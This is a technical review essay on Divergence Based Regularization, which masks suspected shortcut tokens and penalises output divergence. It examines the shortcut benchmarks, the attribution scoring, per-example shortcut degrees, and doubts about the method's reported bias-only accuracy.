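# Masking shortcut tokens and penalising divergence to reduce spurious reliance in language understanding models

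## Shortcut learning and the tests that expose it

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a trained model to base its answers on features that predict the right answer in its training data but not reliably elsewhere. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) similarly defines a shortcut as a feature that stops predicting the label when conditions shift at deployment. Some researchers call these spurious features. In natural language understanding, where models classify the meaning of text, the best-studied shortcuts are crude, such as the word "not" or the number of words two sentences share. A model that relies on them can score around 90% on the usual tests but under 10% on sentence pairs where the shortcut points to the wrong answer.

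In *DBR*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) present Divergence Based Regularization, one of many proposed remedies for shortcut learning. The method hides suspected cue words during training and penalises the model when its answer changes as a result. They tested it on three tasks in which a model judges a pair of sentences.

### How a model learns to judge sentence pairs

Most of this work uses BERT, a neural network that Google released in 2018. During pre-training, BERT learns to fill in hidden words and to tell whether one sentence follows another, using a corpus of more than three billion words. Engineers then fine-tune it for a particular task by adding a single output layer and continuing training on examples that people have labelled.

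For sentence pairs, the standard set-up joins the two sentences into one input and adds a special token used only for classification. (A token is a word or a piece of a word.) The output layer takes the network's internal vector for that token and produces one probability per label. These probabilities sum to 1 and make up the output distribution. With three labels, they might be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the model predicts the label with 0.7.

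Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts the model to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct label. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.36 when *p* is 0.7 and 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. The loss does not depend on which words produced the probability. If "not" is enough to push *p* to 0.99, the loss is already close to zero, and learning what the sentences mean can reduce it only slightly.

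In-domain accuracy, the usual test, cannot detect shortcut reliance. It is measured on held-out data built in the same way as the training data, so the shortcuts work there too. In this literature, an out-of-domain test set is one on which a known shortcut no longer predicts the label.

### Three tasks and their shortcuts

In natural language inference, the model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis (makes it true), contradicts it, or does neither, in which case the label is "neutral". *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) gives the example that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". The training set is MNLI, which has 392,702 pairs.

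MNLI contains at least two shortcuts. "Not" often appears in contradictions, so a model can answer "contradiction" whenever the word is present. The second shortcut is lexical overlap, because the answer is usually "entailment" when every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that fit this rule and 261 that break it. Even those 261 may do little to discourage the shortcut, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise and none in the hypothesis (for example, the premise "I don't care" and the hypothesis "I care"). A model can treat those 133 as a special case of the negation shortcut and keep the overlap rule.

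Each fact verification example pairs a claim with a sentence of evidence and is labelled "supports", "refutes" or "not enough information". FEVER has 242,911 training pairs. In an example from *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019), the claim is that Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life. The evidence describes him as a member of a street gang with roots in Los Angeles, and the label is "refutes".

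Here the shortcut is in the claim. Annotators produced false claims by altering true ones, often by adding a negation. Training claims containing "did not" are labelled "refutes" 83% of the time, and those containing "failed to" 88% of the time. Schuster and colleagues trained a BERT model on the claims alone, and it reached 61.7% accuracy, against 33.3% for always giving the same answer. Most of this advantage seems to come from wording rather than from facts about the world that the model already knows. When they replaced the pre-trained word vectors in a different network with random ones, which carry no such knowledge, accuracy fell only from 57.3% to 54.1%. Evidence still improves accuracy when it is provided. In *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020), RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, scored 61.50% from the claim alone and 88.93% with the evidence added.

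The third task is paraphrase identification. Quora Question Pairs (QQP) has 363,846 training pairs of questions from the website Quora, each labelled "duplicate" or "non-duplicate". *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) illustrates the problem with three phrases about flights. "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights to Florida from NYC" mean the same thing, while "Flights from Florida to New York" uses the words of the first phrase but means something else. QQP has very few pairs that share the same words but differ in meaning. About 1,000 of its pairs contain exactly the same words, and only 20% of those are non-duplicates.

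The overlap shortcut is much stronger in QQP than in MNLI. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, trained a small classifier that saw only measures of word overlap, and it solved almost 80% of the QQP training examples. It gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 on 53% of them, compared with 12% on MNLI. Overlap is hard to target by masking words because it is a relation between two sentences rather than a property of any one word.

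### How the test sets remove the shortcut

HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) tests whether inference models rely on lexical overlap. McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 premise-hypothesis pairs from 30 templates, 1,000 from each, and every hypothesis consists of words from its premise. In a third of the pairs, the hypothesis rearranges those words. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor". In another third, the hypothesis is an unbroken string of words from the premise, such as "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". In the rest, it is a whole clause, such as "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran". Half of the templates produce true entailments and half do not. HANS has only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", so answers of "neutral" and "contradiction" both count as "non-entailment".

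MNLI-hard is a gentler test. Gururangan and colleagues built it in 2018 by selecting the MNLI evaluation pairs that a classifier gets wrong when it sees only the hypothesis. It therefore contains ordinary MNLI sentences but excludes pairs that a telltale word in the hypothesis would give away. Li and colleagues use the version drawn from the development data, where each of the two sets has a little under 10,000 pairs, so it must be smaller than that.

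For FEVER-Symmetric, Schuster and colleagues took 239 claim-evidence pairs and wrote a second pair by hand for each, with the same label but contrary facts. For the Stanley Williams example, they wrote a claim that he moved from Cuba to California at 15, and evidence that he never left Cuba. Each piece of evidence supports the other pair's claim. Pairing both claims with both pieces of evidence gives four pairs, two for each label, and 956 pairs overall. Every claim appears once with "supports" and once with "refutes", so the label cannot be predicted from the claim alone. Two people checked 285 of the pairs and agreed with the labels 94% of the time.

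That was version 1. Version 2 adds new cases and has 708 development pairs and 712 test pairs. Li and colleagues give 712 pairs for both versions, which matches the test set of version 2 but not the published size of version 1.

PAWS (Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling) does for QQP roughly what HANS does for MNLI. Zhang and colleagues used a program to swap words of the same grammatical type in Quora questions, keeping a result only if a language model rated it about as natural as the original. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" became "Can a good person become bad?" Human annotators repaired or rejected clumsy sentences. Five raters then judged each pair, and only pairs on which at least four agreed were kept. The Quora part has 11,988 training pairs and a development set of 677 pairs that serves as the test set.

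### Reading the scores

Accuracy on these sets means little unless we know what a program could score by giving the same answer to every input.

| Test set | Pairs | Best constant answer | BERT after ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 30,000 | 50% | 61.1% (Utama and colleagues) |
| MNLI-hard | under 10,000 | – | 76.8% and 75.9% on its two parts (Utama and colleagues) |
| FEVER-Symmetric v1 | 956 | 50% | 57.9% (Utama and colleagues) |
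| FEVER-Symmetric v2 | 712 | about 50% | 64.4% (Utama and colleagues) |
| PAWS (Quora part) | 677 | about 69% | 33.5% (Zhang and colleagues) |

Always answering "entailment" scores 50% on HANS, and BERT comes close to doing that. In the experiments of McCoy and colleagues, BERT scored between 95% and 99% on the three groups of true entailments and between 4% and 16% on the three groups of non-entailments. It got none of the pairs with swapped subject and object right. Accuracy on the non-entailment half is therefore the informative figure. As long as accuracy on the entailment half stays near 100%, doubling the total and subtracting 100 gives an estimate of non-entailment accuracy. A total of 61.1% thus means a little over 20% on the non-entailment half, and a gain of 6 points in the total means a gain of about 12 points there.

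This shortcut stops working when a method lowers accuracy on the true entailments. A model that merely predicts "non-entailment" more often will also score higher on the informative half, so scores on both halves are needed to distinguish this from better comprehension. Crowd workers did about equally well on both, scoring 75% on the entailments and 77% on the non-entailments, and three linguists averaged 97% overall.

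PAWS is a stricter test. Of its Quora pairs, 31.3% are paraphrases, so a program that always answers "non-duplicate" scores 68.7% if the 677 test pairs have the same mix as the full set. The mix is probably close, because Utama and colleagues report that BERT gets 96.9% of the duplicates and 9.8% of the non-duplicates right, which would give the 33.5% in the table if about 27% of the pairs were duplicates. With either mix, BERT scores about half of what a constant "non-duplicate" would, because it nearly always answers "duplicate" on these pairs. A rise from 33.5% to 50% would be a real change in behaviour but would still leave the model well below that constant answer. Neither DBR nor any method compared with it in the DBR paper reaches 68.7%.

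Models can score below 50% on FEVER-Symmetric because they are trained to choose among three answers, and one of them, "not enough information", is always wrong on this set.

With 712 test pairs and a score near 50%, the standard error from sampling the pairs is about 1.9 points, and for PAWS it is about 1.8. I would not read much into a difference of one or two points on either. HANS is large enough for this error to be small, but its scores also vary with the random seed used in training. Utama and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.1 points across five runs of ordinary BERT. Results from different laboratories can differ by far more, so a method's gain is best measured against a baseline from the same experiment. In *Debiasing Masks*, Meissner, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) report 44.28% on PAWS for an ordinarily fine-tuned BERT, almost 11 points above the figure of Zhang and colleagues.

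### What DBR does about it

BERT can learn these tasks. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, it scored close to 100% on HANS. When Zhang and colleagues added the PAWS training pairs to QQP, its score on PAWS rose from 33.5% to 85.0%, with no loss on QQP. But this approach requires knowing the shortcut beforehand and paying for the counterexamples. Schuster and colleagues judged a large symmetric training set for FEVER too expensive to make.

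DBR leaves the training data as they are and changes the training procedure, in four steps:

1. Fine-tune a BERT model in the ordinary way and measure how much each token contributed to its prediction. The three most influential tokens in each example become its shortcut tokens.
2. Show only those tokens to a very small second model. The more confidently it picks a label, the higher the example's shortcut degree, a score from 0 to 1.
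3. Make a copy of the example and mask its shortcut tokens, with a probability equal to the shortcut degree.
4. Train the final model with the usual cross-entropy loss plus a penalty that grows as its output distributions on the original and on the copy move apart.

The method does not require anyone to label "not" as suspect beforehand. However, it treats a word's influence as a sign of a shortcut, and a word can be influential because it carries the meaning.

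## Finding the tokens to mask

Li and colleagues choose the tokens to mask with an identification model, a BERT model that they fine-tune on the whole training set for 12 epochs and use only for this step. They score each token by its contribution to the probability of the true label and select the top three. This works only if the scores identify the tokens that the model relied on.

### How DBR scores a token

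The scoring method is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017. BERT first turns each token into an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers. The gradient for one of these numbers is the rate at which the output probability would rise if that number rose slightly. Gradients at the real input can mislead. If the model already gives the true label a probability of 0.99, no small change can raise it much, so the gradient may be close to zero even for the word that decided the answer. Integrated gradients works around this by moving from a blank input to the real one in *m* equal steps and averaging the gradients along the way:

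*g* = (*x* − *b*) × (1/*m*) Σ ∇*f*(*b* + (*k*/*m*)(*x* − *b*)), summed over *k* = 1, …, *m*

Here *x* is the real input, *b* is the blank baseline, and *f* is the identification model's probability for the true label. The sum divided by *m* is the average gradient along the path from *b* to *x*. Multiplying it element by element by *x* − *b* gives 768 entries for each token. With enough steps, all the entries add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*b*), so the method divides the total change in probability among the parts of the input. DBR uses a baseline of zeros for every token, so *x* − *b* equals *x*.

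Li and colleagues give each token a single score, the length (L2 norm) of its 768-entry vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Adding up the entries would instead give the token's share of the change in probability, with a minus sign if the token lowered it. Suppose embeddings had only two numbers. A token with entries 0.3 and 0.1 raised the probability by 0.4, and a token with entries −0.3 and −0.1 lowered it by 0.4, but both have length 0.32. A token with entries 0.4 and −0.4 made no difference overall but has the greatest length, 0.57.

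The norm therefore discards the sign, which helps when a shortcut token counts against the true label. For example, when "not" occurs in a pair whose true label is "entailment", a model with the negation shortcut will treat it as evidence against that label. Ranking by the signed sum would put "not" near the bottom, while ranking by the norm can still put it at the top. However, the three selected tokens may include both words that pushed the model towards the right answer and words that pushed it away, and DBR masks them all. DBR also selects three tokens from every example, regardless of the example's length or whether it contains a shortcut.

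### The words it selects on MNLI

To see what the procedure picks, Li and colleagues measured how strongly the selected tokens go with each label. They used local mutual information (LMI), which Schuster and colleagues had earlier applied to FEVER. For a word *w* and a label *l*, it is

LMI(*w*, *l*) = *p*(*w*, *l*) × log(*p*(*l* | *w*) / *p*(*l*))

The probabilities are shares of all the selected tokens. The logarithm is large when the label is much more common with the word than it is overall. Multiplying the logarithm by the share of selected tokens that combine this word with this label keeps rare words from dominating the list.

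Taking three tokens from each MNLI training pair gives about 1.18 million selections. Suppose that a third of them come from contradictions and that the procedure selects one word 30,000 times, 24,000 of them in contradictions. With natural logarithms, that word's LMI for "contradiction" is about 0.018. A word selected only 30 times, always in contradictions, scores about 0.00003, although it predicts the label perfectly.

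For "contradiction", the top words, with their LMI in thousandths, are "not" (22.7), "no" (22.3), "never" (11.7), "don" (3.87), "didn" (2.63) and "cannot" (1.23). So DBR finds the negation shortcut without a list of negation words. The fragments "don" and "didn" appear because BERT splits "don't" and "didn't" at the apostrophe. If DBR masks only "don", the apostrophe and the "t" stay in the sentence and may still reveal the negation.

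The list for "entailment" is much weaker: "the" (8.88), "and" (2.65), "can" (1.25), "many" (0.93), "good" (0.89) and "great" (0.58). None of these words is an obvious reason to think that one sentence follows from another. Li and colleagues conclude from the gap between the lists that robustness work should focus on inputs with negative labels. That does not fit HANS well, where BERT usually errs by answering "entailment" too often.

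They also tried to exclude uninformative words by not masking any word that was among the top ten for both labels. They publish six words for each label, and no word appears in both sets, so it is unclear which words this excluded.

| | DBR | DBR with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| HANS | 68.6 | 68.9 |
| FEVER-Symmetric v1 | 59.2 | 59.4 |
| FEVER-Symmetric v2 | 66.4 | 66.2 |

Accuracy on the MNLI and FEVER development sets and on MNLI-hard did not change. Li and colleagues cite the first two rows as evidence that masking frequent, uninformative words hinders understanding, but do not mention the fall in the third. All three differences are too small to support a conclusion. The fall on version 2 is one or two of its 712 pairs, and the gain on HANS is well below the 1.1 points by which ordinary BERT varied between training runs in Utama and colleagues' experiments.

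The reasoning behind the filter is also doubtful if the top ten are ranked by LMI. A word with a positive LMI for both "entailment" and "contradiction" must be less common than average among selections from neutral pairs, so it does carry information about the label.

### Whether a high score means a shortcut

Li and colleagues illustrate their method with the premise "sweeney we are flying low" and the hypothesis "we are flying low to the ground". Before debiasing, the model gave most weight to "sweeney", which they call the shortcut word. But a surname seems unlikely to occur often enough in MNLI to predict a label. The model may have relied on it for some other reason, or the score may be wrong.

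Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested whether attribution methods find the tokens a model relies on. Those tokens are normally unknown, so they planted shortcuts in three labelled datasets: short sentences from film reviews, full film reviews, and Wikipedia comments rated for toxicity. They enlarged each dataset by 20% with copies of real texts, inserted artificial tokens into the copies, and set the labels according to those tokens. In the simplest version, one token meant label 0 and another meant label 1. In the second, these tokens determined the label only if a further token was present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label.

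They then confirmed that BERT had learned the planted rules. Every model trained on the mixture scored at least 99.7% on new texts whose labels followed the tokens, while models trained on the original data scored 50%. For each attribution method, they then measured the share of planted tokens ranked in first place for the single-token rule and in the first two places for the other rules. The ranges below cover the three collections.

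| Attribution method on BERT | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, all-zero baseline | 29–59% | 35–58% | 31–50% |
| Integrated gradients, mask-token baseline | 69–99% | 50–62% | 47–71% |
| Plain gradient, L2 norm | 99% | 87–99% | 96–100% |

DBR uses the all-zero baseline in the first row. With that baseline, taking many small steps did not improve precision. Bastings and colleagues got the same result with 100 steps, 1,000 steps, and a single gradient multiplied by the input. The mask-token baseline did better when they took gradients of the model's raw score for the label, but its precision fell to between 27% and 80% when they used probabilities, as DBR does.

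These figures do not apply directly to DBR, because Bastings and colleagues summed each token's entries for integrated gradients, whereas DBR takes their L2 norm. For the plain gradient, averaging the entries instead of taking the L2 norm cut precision to between 34% and 46%. Positive and negative entries cancel in an average, and the same may happen in a sum. DBR's version could therefore be much better than the first row suggests, but Bastings and colleagues did not test it.

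DBR also has more room for error, since it keeps three tokens and would catch a planted token ranked third. Its task is harder in other ways. A planted token always determines the label, whereas only 83% of FEVER training claims containing "did not" are labelled "refutes", and a model may rely on such a word only in part. The experiment also used single texts and one training run per setting. Bastings and colleagues recommend the plain gradient with the L2 norm for finding simple token shortcuts in BERT. This method would be easy to try in DBR and would take less compute, because it needs one gradient per example instead of *m*.

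Even a perfect attribution method would show only that a token mattered to the model. The formula does not measure whether the token will still predict the label on other data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some of the selected tokens may be genuine evidence.

### Why no list of tokens contains lexical overlap

Overlap is a relation between two sentences, so a word can contribute to it in one pair and not in another. In the HANS pair "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor", all five words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. "Doctor" adds to the overlap here, but it would not if only the premise mentioned a doctor. A list of shortcut tokens for overlap would have to include every word that two sentences might share, which is nearly the whole vocabulary.

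Masking does not remove the overlap cleanly either. If DBR masks "doctor" in the hypothesis alone, four of the five words still match. If it masks "doctor" in both sentences, the mask token occurs in both, so a count of shared tokens would still show complete overlap. Masking "doctor", "paid" and "actor" in the hypothesis reduces the overlap to two words out of five, but both remaining words are "the".

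Bastings and colleagues left word overlap out of their experiment partly because token scores suit shortcuts made of particular words, and a person would struggle to infer a more abstract rule from a dozen highlighted words. An attribution method could give "doctor" a high score because it matches a word in the other sentence, but DBR would record only the word. This may explain the high LMI of "the" for entailment, since two sentences very often share it.

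DBR still scores higher on HANS than ordinary fine-tuning. Masking some of the matching words may weaken the overlap rule indirectly, or the gain may come from another part of the training procedure.

Even a search that can propose relations between sentences can miss overlap. In Alavi's experiments on MNLI, a language model compared pairs that BERT had classified correctly and confidently with pairs it had misclassified or nearly misclassified. The language model listed differences between the two groups, and Alavi tested them by rewriting pairs to add or remove each property. The tests confirmed differences in style and complexity and, in one run, the word "because", a known sign of "neutral", but they never confirmed overlap or negation.

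This is probably because few MNLI pairs break the overlap rule, so hardly any of BERT's mistakes on similar data would reveal it. Another method in Alavi's study did select reducing lexical overlap as one of its edits, but from a list of 12 rewriting instructions written beforehand.

### Other ways to find shortcuts

Some methods, such as LTGR (Du and colleagues, 2021), start from word statistics. According to Li and colleagues, LTGR models shortcut words as a long-tailed distribution, in which a few words are very frequent and most are rare, and uses that pattern to debias the model. These statistics take little computation, but they show only that a word and a label occur together in the data, and a particular model may not depend on the word.

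Wang and colleagues (2022) compared attributions across datasets, reasoning that a word that matters in one dataset but not in another is more likely to be an accident of the first. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, object that this works only if at least one dataset is free of the shortcut. That is rarely true when annotators wrote both under similar instructions. If they tended to produce contradictions by adding "not" in both datasets, the comparison would make "not" look like sound evidence.

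UNMASK tests a suspected shortcut by removing it and measuring how the prediction changes. To find candidates, a large language model first reads 5,000 training examples in batches, without their labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any sentence pair. Because the code has access to both sentences, it can express overlap directly, for instance by checking whether the number of shared words is more than half the length of the shorter sentence.

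On MNLI, this produced 625 candidates, of which 172 remained after Ravuru and Srivastava removed duplicates and faulty code. They kept patterns that were associated with a label in one part of the data and also in a held-out part, then took the ten with the best combined score for strength, coverage and precision.

The next stage tests whether the trained classifier exploits each pattern. A language model rewrites examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct answer the same. The pattern's own code checks that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the answer hasn't changed. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls by more than 3 points on average, and the fall is statistically significant, UNMASK counts the pattern as exploited. The table lists six of the ten patterns. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the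 pattern.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Change after removal (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | yes | yes |
| Shared words exceed half the shorter sentence | entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | yes | yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | yes | yes |
| Negation word in hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | yes | yes |
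| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise; "no" or "none" in hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise; "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | no | no |

Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed nine of the ten patterns on BERT and six on RoBERTa, confirming the same ones in all three training runs. The ten patterns cover only three kinds of shortcut. Three are versions of lexical overlap, six involve negations or absolutes such as "never", and one concerns length. The language model that proposed them was probably trained on text describing the first two kinds, so these results are weak evidence that UNMASK would find an unknown shortcut.

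RoBERTa did not measurably depend on three of the patterns that BERT used, although both were trained on the same data. Counting words cannot reveal this difference, so the finding supports DBR's decision to look for shortcuts in a trained model and to use the same BERT architecture for the identification model and the final one.

Ravuru and Srivastava also cite the last row as proof that a model need not use a strong association in the data, but this is less certain. The listed change of −7.4 points is about as large as the change for negation, so if it describes BERT, the pattern must have failed the significance test. The pattern occurs in only 1% of contradictions, which may be too few examples to tell whether the model uses it.

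The large effects for overlap also need some caution, because an edit that removes shared words has to express the hypothesis in different words, which can make the entailment harder to recognise even for a model without the shortcut. Ravuru and Srivastava concede that an edit cannot hold everything else fixed, and that removing several patterns at once exaggerates the effect of each. In their audit of 100 accepted rewrites, 94 had kept the correct label.

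Comparing UNMASK with simple word statistics shows a further weakness of token lists. On online comments labelled for toxicity, the ten words most strongly associated with the label were all insults. Insults are a large part of what makes a comment toxic, so a model should not ignore them. UNMASK's ten patterns included mentions of six of the eight identity groups the dataset tracks, such as Muslims and black people. These mentions are much better candidates for shortcuts, because mentioning a group does not make a comment toxic.

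UNMASK confirmed no shortcuts in sentiment classification. Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT once on each of two collections of film reviews and found ten patterns in each collection that predicted the label well, mostly lists of words such as "stupid" or "excellent". Five patterns in one collection and eight in the other occurred often enough to test. Removing them changed the probability by an average of 0.3 and 0.7 points respectively, and none of the changes was significant.

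Such words very likely do affect BERT's predictions. The predictions more likely stay the same because every edit had to preserve the label, so a rewrite that drops "stupid" from a hostile review must express the hostility in other words. With the negation shortcut, BERT's probability for "contradiction" falls when the negation word is removed, even though the correct answer has not changed. DBR deletes a word without restoring its meaning, so its masking cannot distinguish the two cases. It instead uses a score for how much each example as a whole depends on shortcuts.

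## Deciding which examples to mask

DBR selects three tokens even from examples without a shortcut. If a pair can only be judged by reading both sentences, its three most influential tokens are probably real evidence, and masking them removes what the model should learn from. Li and colleagues therefore mask each example with a probability set by its shortcut degree.

An earlier experiment gives a rough idea of how many examples have no shortcut among the tokens that would be masked. In *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021) ranked the words in each example by integrated gradients and checked whether the top words were among the 5% with the highest local mutual information with a label. At least one of the top three words belonged to that group in 66% of MNLI examples, but in only 31% of FEVER examples. The group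 is a crude stand-in for shortcuts, since it includes many stop words and punctuation marks. Even so, masking every example would probably delete useful words from many of them, and from more in FEVER than in MNLI.

### How DBR scores an example

The score comes from a bias-only model, a deliberately weak model that should receive only suspected shortcut information. In DBR it is a one-layer network with 100 hidden units that takes the vectors encoding the three tokens and outputs a probability for each label. Li and colleagues train it for one epoch in batches of 18, using 2,000 examples for MNLI and 3,000 for FEVER, or about 111 and 167 updates.

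Some evidence suggests that barely trained models rely on simple cues. In *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) added a number code to the hypothesis in 30% of MNLI examples, and in most of these the code matched the label. Early in training, BERT correctly classified all of the test pairs with a matching code and almost none of those with a misleading one.

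DBR measures the bias-only model's confidence by the variance of its output. For *K* labels with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, the average probability is always 1/*K*, and the variance is

*v* = Σ (*p*ₖ − 1/*K*)² / (*K* − 1)

With three labels, *v* is 0 when all the probabilities are equal and 1/3 when one of them is 1. DBR then rescales the variances within the batch to get the shortcut degree:

*s* = (*v* − *v*min) / (*v*max − *v*min)

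Dividing by *K* instead of *K* − 1 would change the variances but not *s*. Here is a batch of three examples:

| Bias-only output | Variance | Shortcut degree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.241 | 1 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.103 | 0.37 |
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.023 | 0 |

The second example's masking probability is (0.103 − 0.023) / (0.241 − 0.023) = 0.37. DBR then uses a Bernoulli draw, which is a weighted coin toss, to decide whether to mask each example. It always masks the first example, masks the second 37% of the time, and never masks the third.

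The variance does not depend on the correct label. If the bias-only model gives "entailment" a probability of 0.90, the example has the same variance whether the correct label is "entailment" or "contradiction". Utama and colleagues instead score an example by the probability that a weak model gives to the correct label, which would be 0.90 in the first case and perhaps 0.05 in the second. *IBADR* (2023) uses the same kind of score to guide the generation of new training examples.

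Utama and colleagues' choice makes sense for a method that gives less weight to easy examples, because the model should learn from examples where the shortcut misleads. Ignoring the label seems reasonable for DBR. When "not" occurs in a true entailment, masking it removes a misleading cue, and there is no obvious reason to mask it less often than when it points to the right answer.

Du and colleagues introduced the term "shortcut degree" and calculated it without a bias-only model. An example scored 1 if either of its two most influential words was in the 5% group, and 0 otherwise. They added the similarity between the example's attributions after the first epoch and those at the end of training, on the theory that models learn shortcuts first. They then normalised the sum to between 0 and 1.

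### What rescaling does to the score

The rescaling gives one example in every batch a masking probability of 1 and another a probability of 0, unless all the variances are equal. If the most confident output in a batch is 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, DBR will always mask that example, even though the bias-only model is close to guessing.

The opposite happens in a confident batch. Suppose the outputs are (0.99, 0.005, 0.005), (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.95, 0.03, 0.02). The shortcut degrees are 1, 0.74 and 0, so DBR never masks the third example, even though its highest probability is 0.95. If we add a fourth example with the output (0.50, 0.30, 0.20), the degrees become 1, 0.97, 0.87 and 0. The third example's chance of being a candidate for masking rises from 0 to 87%, only because a less confident example joined the batch. Training usually reshuffles the batches every epoch, so the same example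 can have very different degrees from one epoch to the next.

Rescaling may have a practical purpose. Utama and colleagues found that BERT's predictions had low confidence after one epoch on 5,000 examples, with most of the top probabilities around 0.4. DBR's bias-only model also trains for one epoch. If its outputs are similarly flat, the raw variances would be tiny, and DBR would mask almost nothing without rescaling.

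With fixed limits, an example's probability would not depend on the other examples in its batch. Dividing each variance by its maximum possible value, 1/3, would give the three examples in the table probabilities of 0.72, 0.31 and 0.07 in any batch. Using the smallest and largest variance in the whole training set would also work, and would still stretch a narrow range of outputs.

Calibration affects the score too. A well-calibrated model is right, for example, about 80% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 0.8. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) found in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* that the bias-only models then in use on MNLI and FEVER were poorly calibrated. They also proved that, beyond a certain threshold, a larger calibration error makes debiasing worse. Their proof covers methods that use the bias-only probabilities to adjust the main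 model's learning target, so it does not apply directly to DBR.

But DBR depends on the same kind of probabilities. One correction Xiong and colleagues tried is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. With a constant of 2, the middle example in the table would have a shortcut degree of 0.27 instead of 0.37, while the other two would stay at 1 and 0. Rescaling within a batch therefore hides the effect of poor calibration on the highest and lowest shortcut degrees, but not on those in between.

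### What happens when the draw leaves tokens in place

Li and colleagues do not specify whether DBR draws once per example or once per token. With one draw per example, at a shortcut degree of 0.37, DBR masks all three tokens 37% of the time and none of them 63% of the time. With a separate draw for each token, it masks all three 5% of the time, none 25% of the time, and one or two the remaining 70%. The average number of masked tokens is 1.1 either way, but the training signal differs. Masking only one of the three tokens may leave enough of the shortcut for the model to keep using it.

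When DBR masks nothing, the "altered" copy is identical to the original, so the divergence penalty can be above zero only because of dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training. If the two passes through the model switch off different parts, their outputs will differ slightly and the penalty will push them together, which is a training method in its own right. If they switch off the same parts, the penalty is zero and the example contributes only its cross-entropy loss.

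This could affect much of the training. In the three-example batch, the average shortcut degree is 0.46, so with one draw per example more than half of the copies would be unmasked.

### An accuracy too high for three words

Li and colleagues report that the bias-only model reaches 97.25% accuracy on MNLI and 95.68% on FEVER, which they take as a sign that the three tokens are enough to predict most labels. These figures are suspiciously high. *Mitigating Shortcuts in Language Models with Soft Label Encoding* (He, Deng and colleagues, 2023) reports that BERT, which reads both sentences and was fine-tuned in the ordinary way on the full training sets, scores 84.5% on the MNLI development set and 85.6% on FEVER's. A tiny network that sees three tokens and trains on 2,000 examples should not beat BERT by almost 13 points on MNLI.

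The weak models that Utama and colleagues trained are a closer comparison. Each was a full BERT trained on 2,000 MNLI examples for three epochs, and across ten runs they scored between 61% and 65% on the development set. As one would expect from shortcut reliance, they got 72–77% right on the examples that a simple classifier gets right from the hypothesis alone, but only 48–50% on the examples it gets wrong. A model with 97.25% accuracy can hardly have such a gap.

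The FEVER figure is also hard to reconcile with other results on that dataset. Schuster and colleagues' BERT model reached 61.7% accuracy from the whole claim. Du and colleagues found that only 31% of examples have a word strongly linked to a label among their top three, so it is unclear how three words could determine the label for 95.68% of them.

Li and colleagues took their test examples from the training set, which probably explains part of the result. The identification model had already been trained on those examples and their correct labels for 12 epochs, and a BERT model trained for that long can memorise much of its training data. If the bias-only model gets its encodings from the identification model, its predictions may rely on those memorised labels.

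That depends on what the encodings contain. Li and colleagues call the input an "encoded text representation" of the tokens, which could mean either BERT's input embeddings or its output vectors. The input embedding for "not" has no information about the surrounding words, but the output vector does, because each of BERT's 12 layers mixes information between tokens. If the bias-only model receives output vectors, it may have access to information from the whole sentence pair.

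Several experiments show how much of the context such vectors carry:

- Klafka and Ettinger (2020), in *Spying on your neighbors*, tested whether a token's contextual vector reveals properties of the words around it. It did for every property they tried, often almost perfectly.
- Goyal, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *PoWER-BERT*, took a BERT model fine-tuned to classify sentiment and read its prediction from other tokens instead of the special classification token. Accuracy fell by an average of only 1.2 points from 92.43%.
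- *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) likewise describes the last layer of a fine-tuned BERT as behaving more like a classifier for the task than like a general encoder.

Goyal and colleagues' result is the most worrying for DBR. If almost any token's output vector is enough to recover the model's answer, then three are certainly enough, and the choice of tokens hardly matters. Their example uses single sentences, so the effect may be weaker for sentence pairs.

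A simple control would settle this. Li and colleagues could test the bias-only model on development pairs, which the identification model has not seen, with three kinds of input:

1. the encodings used in DBR, for the three selected tokens
2. the same kind of encodings, for three tokens chosen at random from the pair
3. input embeddings without context, for the three selected tokens

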